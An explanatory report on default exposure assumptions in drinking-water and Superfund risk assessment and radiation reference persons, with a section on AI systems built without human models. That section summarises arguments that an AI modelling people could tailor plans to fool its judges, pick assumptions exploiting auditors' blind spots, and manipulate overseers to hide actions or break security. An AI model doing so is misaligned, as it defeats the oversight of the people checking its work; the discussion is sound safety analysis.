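# Conservative default exposure scenarios as a replacement for behavioral data

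## What default exposure scenarios are and why an AI might need them

A default exposure scenario is a fixed set of assumptions about how people come into contact with a substance. Regulators and designers use one when they have not studied the people themselves. For example, an engineer might design a coating for the inside of drinking-water pipes that contains an additive, a little of which dissolves into the water. Before anyone lays the pipe, the engineer has to know how much of the additive people will swallow. The engineer can soak a coated pipe and measure how much additive dissolves, but the amount swallowed also depends on how much water people drink, which can't be measured by testing the pipe.

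European law supplies the missing part with two numbers. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020), its drinking-water law, regulators can derive the limit for a substance at the tap from the limit that already applies to plastics touching food. They assume that a person drinks 2 litres of water a day, and they allot 10% of the person's total exposure to materials in contact with that water. In FCA/PlasticsEurope's *Updated position paper on positive list for DW materials* (2023), two industry groups give the same assumptions as a single step: divide the food limit by 20. (The arithmetic works because European food law reckons with one kilogram of packaged food a day. A tenth of the amount allowed in that kilogram, spread over two litres, comes to a twentieth per litre.)

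The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/367* (2024) lists the results in a long table, which names the substances that manufacturers may use and, for many of them, the highest concentration allowed at the tap. For one additive, a modified silicone, the limit is 300 micrograms per litre, which converts back to 6 milligrams per kilogram of food when multiplied by 20. The list applies from 31 December 2026, and substances that a member state approved between July 2021 and that date may stay in use until the end of 2032. The industry alliance European Drinking Water was still planning around those dates in June 2026, as its *Requirements in the member states during the transition phase (2027–2032)* (2026) shows.

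An engineer in North America would turn to NSF International's *Health Effects Evaluation and Criteria for Chemicals in Drinking Water* (2019). The standard's stated purpose is to establish the health risk of such substances "under the anticipated use conditions of the product", so someone has to predict how the product will be used.

### From the pipe to the dose

Most of the vocabulary comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) defines the terms. Exposure is contact between a person and a substance, described by its amount, frequency and duration. Dose is the amount that then enters the body. With the coating, exposure happens when the water reaches the mouth. The amount of additive swallowed is the intake dose, and the part that crosses the gut wall is the absorbed dose. The distinction matters because a dose requires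 exposure but does not always follow from it. The terms also cause confusion because toxicologists often use "dose" for what exposure scientists call exposure.

EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011), which compiles the numbers that American assessors use, describes three ways to find out how much of a substance reaches people. Assessors can measure it at the point of contact, for instance by sampling the air a person breathes. They can work backwards from traces in blood or urine. Or they can calculate it from an exposure scenario, which is a stated set of assumptions about who meets the substance, by which route, how often and for how long. The first two methods require people who are already in contact with the substance, and nobody has drunk from the engineer's pipe yet, so the engineer has to use a scenario.

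The calculation is short. For a substance that people swallow, EPA gives the average daily dose as

average daily dose = (concentration × intake rate × exposure duration) ÷ (body weight × averaging time)

With the additive at its limit of 300 micrograms per litre, a person who drinks 2 litres a day takes in 600 micrograms. If the person weighs 60 kilograms and drinks the water every day of the period in question, duration and averaging time cancel, and the dose is 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day. A 12-kilogram child who drinks 0.6 litres of the same water takes in far less of the additive, 180 micrograms, but the dose is 15 micrograms per kilogram, half as much again as the adult's. (The body weights and the child's intake are chosen for easy arithmetic.)

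The equation treats the concentration as constant. A fresh coating may release more in its first weeks than later, and then the engineer has to add up the concentration over time:

E = ∫ C(t) dt, from the start of contact t₁ to its end t₂

Dividing E by the length of the period gives an average concentration that can be used in the dose equation. This step requires only chemistry and physics. EPA warns against using a default for the concentration because concentrations are specific to each site.

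### Bodies and habits

The other terms in the equation are exposure factors, which are numbers that describe a person's body or behavior. Some are physical, like weight and skin area. Others are behavioral, like how many litres of tap water someone drinks, how long they spend in the shower and how many years they live in one home.

How long people live in a home can affect their exposure as much as how much water they drink. Suppose the coating is in the pipes of a single apartment block and the additive causes cancer. Assessors have traditionally averaged the dose of a carcinogen over a 70-year lifetime. A tenant who takes in 10 micrograms per kilogram per day and moves out after 7 years has a lifetime average of 1 microgram per kilogram per day. A tenant who takes in the same daily dose for 35 years has an average of 5. The water and pipes are the same for both, so the difference comes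 from rents, jobs, family and the other things that determine when people move.

Bodily factors are also easier to determine. EPA points out that anyone can weigh a person, whereas researchers have to measure certain soil elements in children's feces to learn how much soil the children swallow. The agency therefore gives each value it recommends a confidence rating, which is lower for soil ingestion because it is hard to measure. Bodily factors and habits do overlap, since heavier people tend to eat more, and how much air someone breathes depends on both lung size and whether the person is sitting or running.

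EPA states that human activities, unlike substances, cannot be predicted from first principles. Assessors treat them as random variables and describe them with distributions taken from observation. A designer with a perfect command of chemistry could work out how fast the additive leaves the coating, and might even use physiology to estimate a rough minimum for how much water a body needs. But someone would still have to collect data on people to learn whether they get that water from the tap, from bottles or from tea at the office.

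To make a default, somebody collects that knowledge and fixes it as a number. Assessors use the default unless someone supplies and justifies better data for the specific case. The water-intake data in the *Handbook* come from a national health survey of 2003 to 2006, and EPA describes its recommended values as suggestions that an assessor may change. An engineer who had surveyed the future users of the pipe could use the survey result instead of the national figure.

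Assessors use percentiles to choose a single number from a survey. The 95th percentile of water intake is the amount that 95% of the people surveyed do not exceed. The *Handbook*'s summary tables generally give an average and an upper percentile for each factor, the 95th where the data allow. An assessor who wants a cautious result can enter high values for the one or two factors that matter most and averages for the rest. EPA calculates its "reasonable maximum exposure", the highest exposure reasonably expected at a site, in roughly this way.

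### How well a default protects

A default can be judged by its coverage and its margin. Coverage is the share of a stated group whose real exposure is at or below the default. Margin is the ratio of the default to one person's real exposure. For example, if 9,000 of a town's 10,000 residents drink 2 litres of tap water a day or less, and exposure to the additive depends only on how much they drink, then a default of 2 litres has a coverage of 90%. For a resident who drinks 1 litre, the margin is 2, so the default is twice their real exposure. For a resident who drinks 4 litres, the margin is 0.5, so they take in twice what the designer allowed for.

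Coverage depends on the group for which it is stated. If the 1,000 heavy drinkers in the town are mostly roofers and road workers, coverage is 90% for the town but could be close to zero for its road crews. The same problem can occur on a larger scale with a national survey, and EPA tells users of the *Handbook* to check whether its data fit the population they are assessing.

A higher default is not always better, because a very large margin can rule out a safe and useful product. Suppose regulators assumed 10 litres a day, which would cover practically everyone. The limit for the silicone additive would fall from 300 micrograms per litre to 60. A coating that releases 100 micrograms per litre would fail, even though someone who drinks 2 litres a day would take in only a third of what the present limit allows. The engineer would have to find another coating, which might corrode sooner or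 release something that toxicologists know less about.

This reference uses the term "protective accuracy", which regulators do not use, to mean how closely the protection a default gives matches what knowledge of real behavior would give, judged by coverage and margin. A default can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The 10-litre assumption has excellent coverage but poor margins, while the 2-litre assumption has better margins for most of the imaginary town but leaves a tenth of it uncovered. With a survey of the town, the engineer could choose the same coverage deliberately and would also know who the uncovered people were, which the default alone cannot show.

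### Why withhold human models from an AI

Everything so far applies whether the engineer is a person or a machine. A human engineer who doubts the 2 litres can think of a cousin who lays asphalt in July and drinks more than that. An AI system that has learned from human writing can draw on similar examples. Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that could not, and such a system would have to rely on the default.

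Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, made the case in 2019. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a system as broadly capable as a person. They used "human models" to mean a system's models of human preferences and, more generally, of how people think and behave. In this report, a human model is a representation inside an AI system that predicts what people think, want or do, and a restricted AI is one that its developers deliberately build or train to have no human models.

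Their main reason concerns audits. They imagine an AI that designs the public transport of a new city. The developers first run it on invented city data, and it returns sensible-looking plans with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the developers should then build what it proposes for the real city depends a good deal on whether the system models people. Humans judge the plan, so if the system has learned what humans approve of, a plan can look good because it is good or because the system has fitted it to its judges, and the judges can't easily tell which. If the system knows only about transport, a plan that looks good is better evidence of a good plan. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the system that models people to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests, so that the higher the score climbs, the less it shows about the student's grasp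 of the subject.

They concede that withholding human models doesn't remove the problem. Developers who keep rejecting plans that look bad and adjusting the system until its plans look good also push it towards plans that fool them. They expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system. This comparison rests on intuition, and they report no experiment.

A laboratory can measure what the pipe coating releases, and the result doesn't depend on what the designer knows about the laboratory's staff. Assumptions about how people use the water are harder to check, so an AI that understood its reviewers could choose the plausible assumptions that most favored its coating. A default that someone else set beforehand removes that choice, which is one reason to use defaults even with an AI that does know about people.

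The second reason is manipulation. A system trying to hide its actions or break through its security could use a good psychological model of the people in charge to predict which mistakes they were likely to make. Kumar and Garrabrant consider designs that model people to be close to designs that manipulate them, so a small error could lead from modelling to manipulation.

Their third reason is ordinary bugs. If a programmer gets a sign wrong, the system could pursue the opposite of its goal. A system meant to solve puzzles would then be bad at puzzles, but the result could be terrible if the goal was a detailed account of what people want. Even a correct account of human values carries a risk, because an outsider could threaten those values to control the system. More speculatively, they worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. It might also act as an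 agent in its own right, though they think the added risk from this is small. They say their arguments aren't meant to be decisive, and they grant that a system without human models is hard to put to good use.

A year later, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) described a way to build one under the name "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which partly reveal what happens inside a model, to check that its reasoning covers nothing else. He hoped that such a model would be much less able to trick people. But he noted that it might still create another model with a broader scope, and that the limits on its training would also limit what it could do. His examples of what it could do well, protein folding and nanotechnology, require no knowledge of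 anyone's habits.

Both texts introduce an idea without describing a finished system. Developers do not build the leading AI systems of 2026 this way. They train them on enormous amounts of human writing, and Kumar and Garrabrant thought a system trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated world.

A STEM AI could do only part of the work on the pipe coating. It might invent the coating and calculate the additive's concentration at the tap, but it could not work out how much of the water people drink. Its developers could give it the figure of 2 litres a day. That figure describes what people do, but it is a constant, and a system cannot use it to find an auditor's blind spots. The developers could also supply a body weight, a number of years in one home and a worst-case way of using each product, all fixed in advance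 by people who had studied other people. Can fixed assumptions about behavior replace knowledge of it?

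## How a reasonable maximum exposure is calculated and how cautious it is

Some of the best-documented defaults come from Superfund, the American program for cleaning up contaminated land. EPA staff at a Superfund site have to estimate how much of a solvent or metal in the ground will reach residents, sometimes before anyone lives there. In its *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (1989), EPA told them to base their decisions on the reasonable maximum exposure (RME), "the highest exposure that is reasonably expected to occur at a site."

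Until then assessors had generally calculated two cases, an average and an upper bound. The gap between them gave some idea of the uncertainty, but EPA thought the upper bound could lie above any exposure that could really happen, and the average was lower than what much of the population might take in. The RME is a single case that should lie well above the average and still be possible. EPA attached no percentile to the definition. It said assessors can't decide what is "reasonable" from numbers alone and also have to use professional judgment.

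Some of the caution comes from the assessor's choice of exposed person, made before any calculation. Residents usually have the highest exposure because they may be at home day and night for years, while a worker leaves after eight hours. EPA therefore tells assessors to assume that people will live on a site in the future if that seems possible, even if a factory stands there now. They can drop the assumption where the chance is extremely small, for example on an industrial plot in a very rural area. In the *Human Health Evaluation Manual, Supplemental Guidance* (1991), which set the program's standard defaults, Fields and Diamond of EPA added that assessors who model future exposure shouldn't count on existing fences to keep trespassers out.

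### The equation and its inputs

For one route of exposure, such as drinking water, EPA calculates

intake = (C × IR × EF × ED) ÷ (BW × AT)

C is the concentration in the water in milligrams per litre, IR is the intake rate in litres per day, EF is the exposure frequency in days per year, and ED is the exposure duration in years. BW is body weight in kilograms and AT is the averaging time in days. The result is in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. This is the dose equation used for the pipe coating, except that it splits the exposure time into days per year and number of years.

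Fields and Diamond describe the RME as a combination of upper-bound and mid-range values that is both protective and reasonable. They expressly did not want the worst possible case, which an assessor would get by entering the highest possible value for every input. How cautious the RME is therefore depends mostly on which inputs are high and which are mid-range.

In 1989 EPA told assessors to use the 95th percentile of the intake rate and of the time people are exposed, or the 90th if the 95th was not available. EPA said there were usually no data on exposure time, and told assessors to make a reasonably conservative estimate in that case.

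For the concentration, EPA uses an average, because someone who drinks from a well for years won't get the highest concentration every day. Assessors can only estimate this average from samples, so they use its 95% upper confidence limit, which allows for the chance that the samples came out low. When the samples are few or vary widely, this limit can be higher than any measured concentration. The assessor then uses the highest measured value.

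EPA also uses an average for body weight, even though a lower weight would give a higher dose, because the smallest person is unlikely to drink the most. Combining a 95th-percentile intake with a 5th-percentile weight would describe very few people. Combining it with a 95th-percentile weight wouldn't give a maximum either, because a smaller person could still drink more per kilogram. EPA judged that the average weight, together with the other inputs, gave the best estimate of the RME, so the default already relies on an assumption about how body weight and drinking habits are related.

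The averaging time depends on the type of harm. Assessors average doses of carcinogens over 70 years, on the assumption that a high dose over a short period is equivalent to a low dose over a long one. EPA admits that this becomes problematic when exposures are intense and rare. For other long-term poisons, assessors average over the period of exposure, so the number of years cancels out of the equation.

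### Where the numbers come from

Fields and Diamond issued standard defaults because assessors in different EPA regions were using different numbers for the same habits. An agency working group formed in Albuquerque in 1990 to deal with the inconsistency.

According to Fields and Diamond, the military originally used the figure of 2 litres of water a day to calculate how many tank trucks it needed. By 1991, EPA's water office was using it to set drinking-water standards. Survey data supported the figure already in use, which happened to be close to the 90th percentile of measured intake. It was also close to the eight glasses a day that health authorities used to recommend.

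The figure of 350 days a year is based on even less evidence. In 1989 EPA had assumed that residents were at home every day of the year, which critics inside and outside the agency called too cautious. The working group looked for data on how many days people spend at home, but the travel surveys recorded how long pleasure trips lasted, not how often people took them. So the group used the common assumption that workers take two weeks of vacation, and rounded that to 15 days away from home.

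The default of 30 years in one home was a 90th-percentile value from an early edition of EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook*. EPA had warned in 1989 that the data behind it might underestimate how long people stay. The default of 50 milligrams a day for soil swallowed by workers came from a pilot study of six people. Fields and Diamond acknowledge the study's drawbacks, but it was the only one that had measured how much soil adults swallow without relying on a model.

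After EPA published the 2011 edition of the *Handbook*, regional risk assessors went through the defaults again. Stalcup (2014), in *Human Health Evaluation Manual, Supplemental Guidance*, issued the revised values, with a source for each. These are the ones that matter for drinking water:

| Factor | Before 2014 | Since 2014 | Basis of the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water intake, adult | 2 L/day | 2.5 L/day | 90th percentile of adults who drink the water |
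| Water intake, child under 6 | 1 L/day | 0.78 L/day | Average of 90th percentiles for the age groups |
| Time in one home | 30 years | 26 years | 90th percentile of current residence time |
| Days at home | 350 per year | 350 per year | Carried over from 1991 |
| Body weight, adult | 70 kg | 80 kg | Mean |
| Body weight, child under 6 | 15 kg | 15 kg | Mean |
| Lifetime, for carcinogens | 70 years | 70 years | Carried over from 1989 |

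The water figures are based only on people who drink the water, so those who drink none don't lower the percentile. Stalcup kept the default of 350 days a year, which assumes a two-week vacation, because the *Handbook* contained no better figure. Stalcup also withdrew the default for locally caught fish, since the amount people eat varies widely from place to place.

The *Handbook* had recommended higher values for some of these factors, including 33 years, a 95th percentile, for time in one home. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Update of Standard Default Exposure Factors* (2015) explains that the agency's regional assessors chose 90th percentiles to maintain the "historic mix of upper-bound and mid-range values". The old water and residence defaults had been 90th percentiles, so the assessors used the same percentile for the new ones.

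Keeping each input at the same percentile as before makes the new defaults comparable with the old, but this is a justification from precedent. Assessors still don't know which percentile of the population's exposure the result represents.

The same document keeps other old defaults. The *Handbook* recommended a lifetime of 78 years, but the assessors kept 70 while the *Handbook*'s compilers reconsidered that figure. Fields and Diamond had assumed that people drink half their daily water at work "until data become available". In 2015 EPA still recommended half, now 1.25 litres, and quoted their sentence as the reason.

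EPA's *Update for Chapter 3 of the Exposure Factors Handbook* (2019) has since used newer data to replace the chapter on which Stalcup's water intake figures are based. The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a US public health agency, used the new chapter to set drinking-water rates for each age group. According to its guidance, its old defaults were 2 litres for adults and 1 litre for children.

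There is no sign that Superfund has done the same. The program publishes tables of concentrations that assessors use to screen sites. The change log in EPA's *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs)* (2024) lists many new toxicity values between November 2022 and November 2024 but no change to the residential water defaults. In July 2026, North Carolina's environmental regulator, NC DEQ, wrote in *What's New* (2026) that EPA had not updated the tables since November 2024. Texas was further behind. The Texas Administrative Code's *Standard Exposure Factors* (2024) still had 2 litres, 30 years and 70 kilograms.

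The Superfund Solutions Initiative, which EPA announced in June 2026, could lead to a revision. One step is to align risk assessment with what the agency calls "gold-standard science", according to Antea Group's *EPA's Superfund Cleanup Reforms* (2026). But National Law Review's *EPA Launches Superfund Solutions Initiative to Accelerate Cleanups* (2026) notes that the initiative sets no new regulatory requirements.

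### A glass of water, worked through

Suppose a well contains 1 microgram per litre of a carcinogen, and a family moves in next to it when their child is born. Children drink more per kilogram than adults, so the assessor calculates the first six years separately. With the 2014 defaults, the litres of water per kilogram of body weight are

child: 6 years × 350 days × 0.78 L ÷ 15 kg = 109.2 L/kg

adult: 20 years × 350 days × 2.5 L ÷ 80 kg = 218.75 L/kg

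The total is 327.95 litres per kilogram. Dividing by the 25,550 days in 70 years and multiplying by the concentration, 0.001 milligrams per litre, gives a lifetime average of about 0.0000128 milligrams per kilogram per day. A third of this comes from the six years of childhood.

The calculation assumes that a person drinks 0.78 litres a day until their sixth birthday, then immediately becomes an 80-kilogram adult who drinks 2.5 litres a day, and moves away permanently at 26. This is unrealistic, and EPA refers assessors who need finer age groups to the *Handbook*. The simplification matters little if intake per kilogram of body weight stays fairly constant from school age onwards, which is roughly what EPA assumed for drinking water in 1989.

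The same two steps with the old values give 140 litres per kilogram for the child and 240 for the adult, 380 in all, so the 2014 update lowered the estimated dose by 14%. The calculation now assumes that adults drink a quarter more, but also that they weigh more, which cancels more than half of that increase. Most of the reduction comes from the child's lower intake and the shorter stay. EPA expected a similar slight decrease for most chemicals.

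However, whether the defaults have become more or less cautious since 1991 depends on whether the child-and-adult split is applied to both sets of values. For drinking water, Fields and Diamond considered only adults, which gives 30 years × 350 days × 2 litres ÷ 70 kilograms, or 300 litres per kilogram. The current estimate is 9% higher than that.

Other choices change the result by similar amounts. If the regional assessors had accepted the *Handbook*'s 33 years, the total would be 404.5 litres per kilogram, 23% above the present figure. Assuming a lifetime of 78 years would lower the daily average by 10%.

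If the substance isn't a carcinogen, the years of exposure cancel out of the calculation, so the result doesn't depend on when the family moves. The same well gives the child a dose of 0.050 micrograms per kilogram per day and the adult 0.030, and the child's dose alone determines the result.

To turn a dose into a limit, assessors run the calculation backwards. Suppose toxicologists put the carcinogen's lifetime cancer risk at 0.1 (an invented figure) for every milligram per kilogram per day. At 1 microgram per litre, the risk is then 1.28 in a million. If the target is one in a million, one of the levels EPA uses for its screening tables, the limit is 0.78 micrograms per litre, counting only exposure from drinking. With the older total of 380 litres per kilogram, the limit would have been 0.67. A well with 0.7 micrograms per litre therefore passes under the newer assumption about how long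 people stay in their homes, but would have failed under the older one.

### How caution compounds

Each input is only modestly cautious on its own. One resident in ten drinks more than the default, and one in ten stays longer. But far fewer than one in ten do both, so a dose calculated from two 90th percentiles lies above the 90th percentile of doses. Critics of Superfund call this compounding, and its size can be derived in a few steps.

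Suppose exposure is the product of n independent factors that vary from person to person. Suppose also that each factor is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve. Lognormal quantities can't be negative, and a few people have values far above everyone else's, which is a fair first description of water intake or length of stay. The logarithm of exposure is the sum of the factors' logarithms. If these all have the same standard deviation, σ, their variances add up to nσ², so the logarithm of exposure has a standard deviation of σ√n.

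The assessor now sets k of the factors at a high percentile and leaves the others at their medians. If the high percentile lies z standard deviations above the middle of its curve (the "normal score"), the logarithm of the calculated exposure lies kzσ above the middle of its own. Dividing by σ√n gives the normal score of the result:

score = z × k ÷ √n

The z-score for the 95th percentile is 1.645. With four factors, all at the 95th percentile, the combined z-score is 1.645 × 4 ÷ 2 = 3.29, which corresponds to the 99.95th percentile. In a town of 10,000, about five people would have a higher exposure. If the assessor sets only two of the four factors high, the combined z-score is 1.645, so the result is the 95th percentile. Setting three high gives the 99.3rd percentile.

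A mix of high and mid-range values can produce the result EPA hopes for. The number of high values needed is the square root of the number of factors, so four factors need two high values and nine would need three.

The difference in dose is larger than it looks from the percentiles. If σ is 0.6 for each of the four factors, a person at the 95th percentile takes in about 7 times as much as the median person, while the calculation with four high values gives about 52 times the median. A regulator who used that calculation to protect 95% of the town would be designing for a dose about 7 times higher than necessary.

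Some factors vary more than others, so how cautious the result is depends on whether the assessor chose cautious values for the ones that vary most. Almost everyone spends between 300 and 365 days a year at home, so a high value for frequency adds little. Length of stay varies far more. As an example, the 2014 values of 2.5 litres and 26 years can be taken as 90th percentiles, with made-up medians of 1 litre and 8 years. If everyone has the same weight and is home equally often, the default resident is at about the 96th percentile of the town, with a dose about 20% above the 95th percentile, which is cautious but not extreme.

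Correlation between the inputs can raise or lower this coverage. If people who drink a lot of tap water also tend to stay in their homes for a long time, more residents do both, and the default covers fewer people. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, coverage in the example falls from 96% to 93%. With perfect correlation it falls to 90%, because the heavy drinkers and the long stayers are the same people, so combining the two high values adds no extra caution. If heavy drinkers tend to move sooner, a correlation of −0.5 raises coverage to 99.4%. Accounting for body weight usually makes the default more cautious, because larger people drink more, so intake per kilogram varies less than it would if the two were unrelated.

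A table of separate defaults can't show whether people who drink more water also tend to live in one place longer. Two towns could have identical survey results for water intake and residence time, yet the same default could leave 4% of one town uncovered and 7% of the other. To detect the difference, surveyors would have to ask the same people both questions.

Uncertainty about the concentration affects all residents in the same way, because everyone on the same well drinks the same water, even though some drink more than others. If the assessor's upper confidence limit is twice the true average, every resident's real dose is half the calculated dose, and the estimate covers a larger share of the town. If the samples missed the worst of the pollution, that error also affects everyone. When one number combines caution about unusual drinking habits with caution about the well, readers can't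 tell how much each contributes.

### Whether the result is too cautious

In the early 1990s several risk analysts used the arithmetic of compounding to criticize EPA's practice. Burmaster and Harris, in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments* (1993), argued that assessors who followed the Superfund guidance multiplied so many high inputs that the result went well beyond a reasonable maximum. Bogen described the general case in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (1994). If every input is set at some upper percentile, their product falls at a higher one, and the gap depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each is, and which percentile the assessor chose. Cullen, in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994), examined ways to measure the effect.

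The mathematics isn't disputed, but it applies only to the extent that the inputs are high. EPA's 1989 list mixes 95th percentiles for intake and time with an upper confidence limit for concentration and an average for body weight. The 2014 defaults are slightly less cautious. With two high inputs, as in the drinking-water example, the excess is small. It grows when the assessor adds a pessimistic concentration and a pessimistic toxicity value, and EPA's cancer potency figures are usually upper bounds.

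Finkel, a risk analyst, rejected the idea that risk assessment is uniformly too cautious. He had answered earlier criticism of this kind in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). Some assumptions in risk assessment exaggerate the risk, but others understate it. For example, assessors commonly treat people as equally susceptible to a given dose, when some are much more susceptible than others. They may also leave out a route of exposure or the combined effect of several chemicals. Cautious values for the inputs they do include would make up for such omissions only by chance.

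The default's margin of caution also depends on whether the comparison is with the median or the mean resident. Lognormal distributions have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. In the example with the made-up medians, the default resident's intake is about eight times the median but only about four times the mean. Estimating the total harm in the town requires the mean, because cancer risk in EPA's model is proportional to dose and the few people with very high doses contribute a large share of the total.

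Neither camp had much evidence about what people at actual sites were taking in, and they argued mostly about calculations. The critics showed convincingly that combining several upper bounds can produce an estimate far above the intended level. But as Finkel objected, this doesn't show that real people are safer than the estimates suggest, because the derivation assumes that the list of factors is complete.

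### What excess caution costs

The economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that overestimating risks can lead to less protection, because some risks are exaggerated more than others. A regulator who ranks hazards by their cautious estimates will tend to prioritize the ones scientists understand least, because greater uncertainty raises the estimate.

Suppose a regulator can afford to clean up only one of two sites. At site A, where the data are good, the expected number of cancers is 2 and the cautious estimate is 4. At site B, where the data are poor, the expected number is 0.5 and the cautious estimate is 10. If the regulator ranks the sites by the cautious estimates, it will clean up site B and prevent an expected 0.5 cancers instead of 2. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted risk assessors to report expected values and leave any caution to the officials who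 make the decision, so that everyone can see how much is applied.

In *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (1997), Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins recalculated the risks from real Superfund assessments, using average values instead of upper-bound ones for inputs such as concentration, intake and duration. The estimated risks fell substantially, enough to move some sites from the range where EPA expects a cleanup to the range where its managers have discretion.

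In *How Costly Is "Clean"?* (1999), Hamilton and Viscusi then estimated the cost of the cleanups at a sample of 150 sites. They estimated that at most of these sites the cleanup would prevent less than 0.1 cases of cancer and would cost more than $100 million per case prevented. A small part of the spending accounted for nearly all of the cases prevented.

Cautious defaults do not fully explain the high cost per cancer prevented. The RME is calculated for one person, regardless of how many people live near the site, so a polluted well that serves one farmhouse gets the same calculated risk as one that serves a town. Cleaning up the farmhouse well would cost a great deal per cancer prevented even if EPA knew exactly how much water the farmer drank. Congress and EPA may have good reasons to protect the farmer anyway, and a cleanup also prevents other illnesses and restores groundwater, which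 a count of cancers leaves out. The 1997 recalculation is better evidence about the defaults than the cost figures are, because it changes only the exposure inputs.

A designer will rank two pipe coatings correctly if the same default applies to both and their concentrations are equally well known, because the assumed litres drunk and years of exposure cancel out. The ranking can go wrong when two products reach people by different routes, such as drinking water and house dust, because EPA's soil and dust defaults come from different studies and may be more or less cautious than its drinking water defaults.

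### Simulating the population instead

*Process for Conducting Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (EPA, 2001) describes an alternative to the single calculation, called Monte Carlo simulation. The assessor replaces each fixed input with a distribution. A computer then picks a random value from each distribution and calculates the dose for one simulated resident. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the doses from lowest to highest. The assessor can then choose a percentile of the dose directly, without guessing which mix of inputs might produce it.

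EPA placed the RME between the 90th and the 99.9th percentile of the simulated results and suggested the 95th as the usual starting point. This gave the RME a numerical meaning that the 1989 definition lacked, but the range is still very wide. In the town of 10,000, anywhere from ten to a thousand people could have exposures above the RME, so choosing a percentile still takes some judgment about what is reasonable.

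EPA still has assessors begin with the older, single calculation and run a simulation only if the extra information might change the decision. If a site passes or fails by a factor of a hundred, there is little point in working out whether the default resident is at the 95th percentile or the 99th.

The simulation solves the compounding problem, and it can separate differences between people from uncertainty about the site if the assessor runs the two in separate loops. But it needs far more information about behavior than the defaults do. A default intake rate requires only one percentile, which someone finds and the assessor copies, while a simulation requires the whole distribution, including the upper tail, where surveys have the fewest respondents. The assessor also needs to know how the habits are correlated, because drawing each value independently produces the error shown in the correlation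 example.

The length of the survey also matters. If researchers ask people what they drank over two days, some of the highest answers will come from people who had been gardening in the heat and normally drink much less. Two-day intakes therefore vary more from person to person than yearly averages do. An assessor who uses the two-day data to simulate 26 years of drinking will create some residents who drink as much every day as those people did in the heat. Correcting this requires repeated observations of the same people.

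Stalcup's table shows how little data of this kind was available even for the single calculation. It had no new figure for the days residents spend at home or for how often workers are on site. An assessor who wants distributions for these has to invent both their shape and their center, and the simulation will then use them to calculate a dose at a given percentile. The single figure of 350 days is at least easy to recognize as an assumption about vacations.

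## Standard reference persons and their assigned habits

EPA's drinking-water calculation describes a resident by little more than a weight, a daily intake and a length of stay. Radiation protection has to specify far more about the body. In this field, "dose" means the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, weighted for the harm it does and measured in sieverts. When someone swallows a radioactive substance, the dose to an organ depends on how much of the substance reaches it, how long the substance stays there and how heavy the organ is. Physicists can't measure these things for everyone who lives near a nuclear plant, so they calculate the dose for a standard person.

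### A standard body

Modellers had used a 70-kilogram "standard man" since at least the 1920s, according to *The reference individual of radiation protection*. In 1949 American, British and Canadian health physicists met at Chalk River in Canada and agreed on a common version so that they could compare their dose estimates. They fixed the masses of 25 organs and tissues, the body's content of 15 chemical elements and its daily intake and output of water, along with some data on the lungs and gut.

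The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an advisory body whose recommendations most countries follow in their radiation laws, developed standard man into Reference Man. Its *Report of the Task Group on Reference Man* (Publication 23, 1975) lists his organ masses, chemical composition and physiology. He is a white man between 20 and 30 years old who weighs 70 kilograms and is 170 centimetres tall. He lives as Western Europeans or North Americans do, in a climate that averages 10 to 20 °C.

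ICRP's Reference Man represents a small part of the population. The University of Groningen's *Reference man* warns that the figures come from healthy young men and that a real person's values may differ greatly. Publication 23 included data on women, but the calculations usually used the man. Children's doses can be very different from adults'. By ICRP's later figures, a one-year-old who swallows a given amount of radioactive iodine-131 receives about eight times the adult dose, mainly because the child's much smaller thyroid absorbs the energy.

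ICRP revised its reference bodies in Publication 89 (2002). *Reference individual*, an entry in the commission's online encyclopedia ICRPaedia, defines them as a set of idealised males and females of various ages. The adult man now weighs 73 kilograms and is 176 centimetres tall, and the woman weighs 60 kilograms and is 163 centimetres tall. There are also reference values for a newborn and for children aged 1, 5, 10 and 15.

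The two adults merge again when assessors calculate a single figure for the whole body, the effective dose. Under the 2007 Recommendations, ICRP (2007) averages the dose to each organ over the two sexes, multiplies it by a weight for that organ's sensitivity, and adds up the results:

effective dose = Σ organ weight × (male organ dose + female organ dose) ÷ 2

If an organ receives 8 units in the man and 12 in the woman, the formula uses the average, 10, which is a sixth less than the woman's dose. ICRP intends the effective dose for setting and checking limits, and it does not describe any individual's risk.

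The reference persons now exist as computer models. ICRP's *Adult Reference Computational Phantoms* (2009) presents a man and a woman built from medical scans of real people. The scanned man weighed 69 kilograms, so the modellers adjusted his model to match the reference. ICRP has since added children and has used the models in preparing new dose figures for members of the public. A more recent set of adult models also includes bodies at the 10th and 90th percentiles of height and weight, though only for the Caucasian population. For penetrating radiation, the finer adult models left the effective doses unchanged.

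ICRP began reviewing its whole system in 2021. These reviews are slow. ICRP discussed the 2007 text for eight years before adopting it, and that text is still the basis for the reference persons.

### From a body to a diet

A more accurate body doesn't tell an assessor what the person eats. For radioactive material in food, the calculation is

yearly dose = concentration in the food × amount eaten per year × dose coefficient

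The dose coefficient, in sieverts per becquerel swallowed, includes all the assumptions about the reference body. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. For an adult and caesium-137, the coefficient is 0.000000013 sieverts per becquerel. If fish contains 100 becquerels of caesium-137 per kilogram, a reference adult who eats 10 kilograms a year receives 13 microsieverts, and one who eats 100 kilograms receives 130. The two adults have identical organs, so the tenfold difference comes from how much fish they eat.

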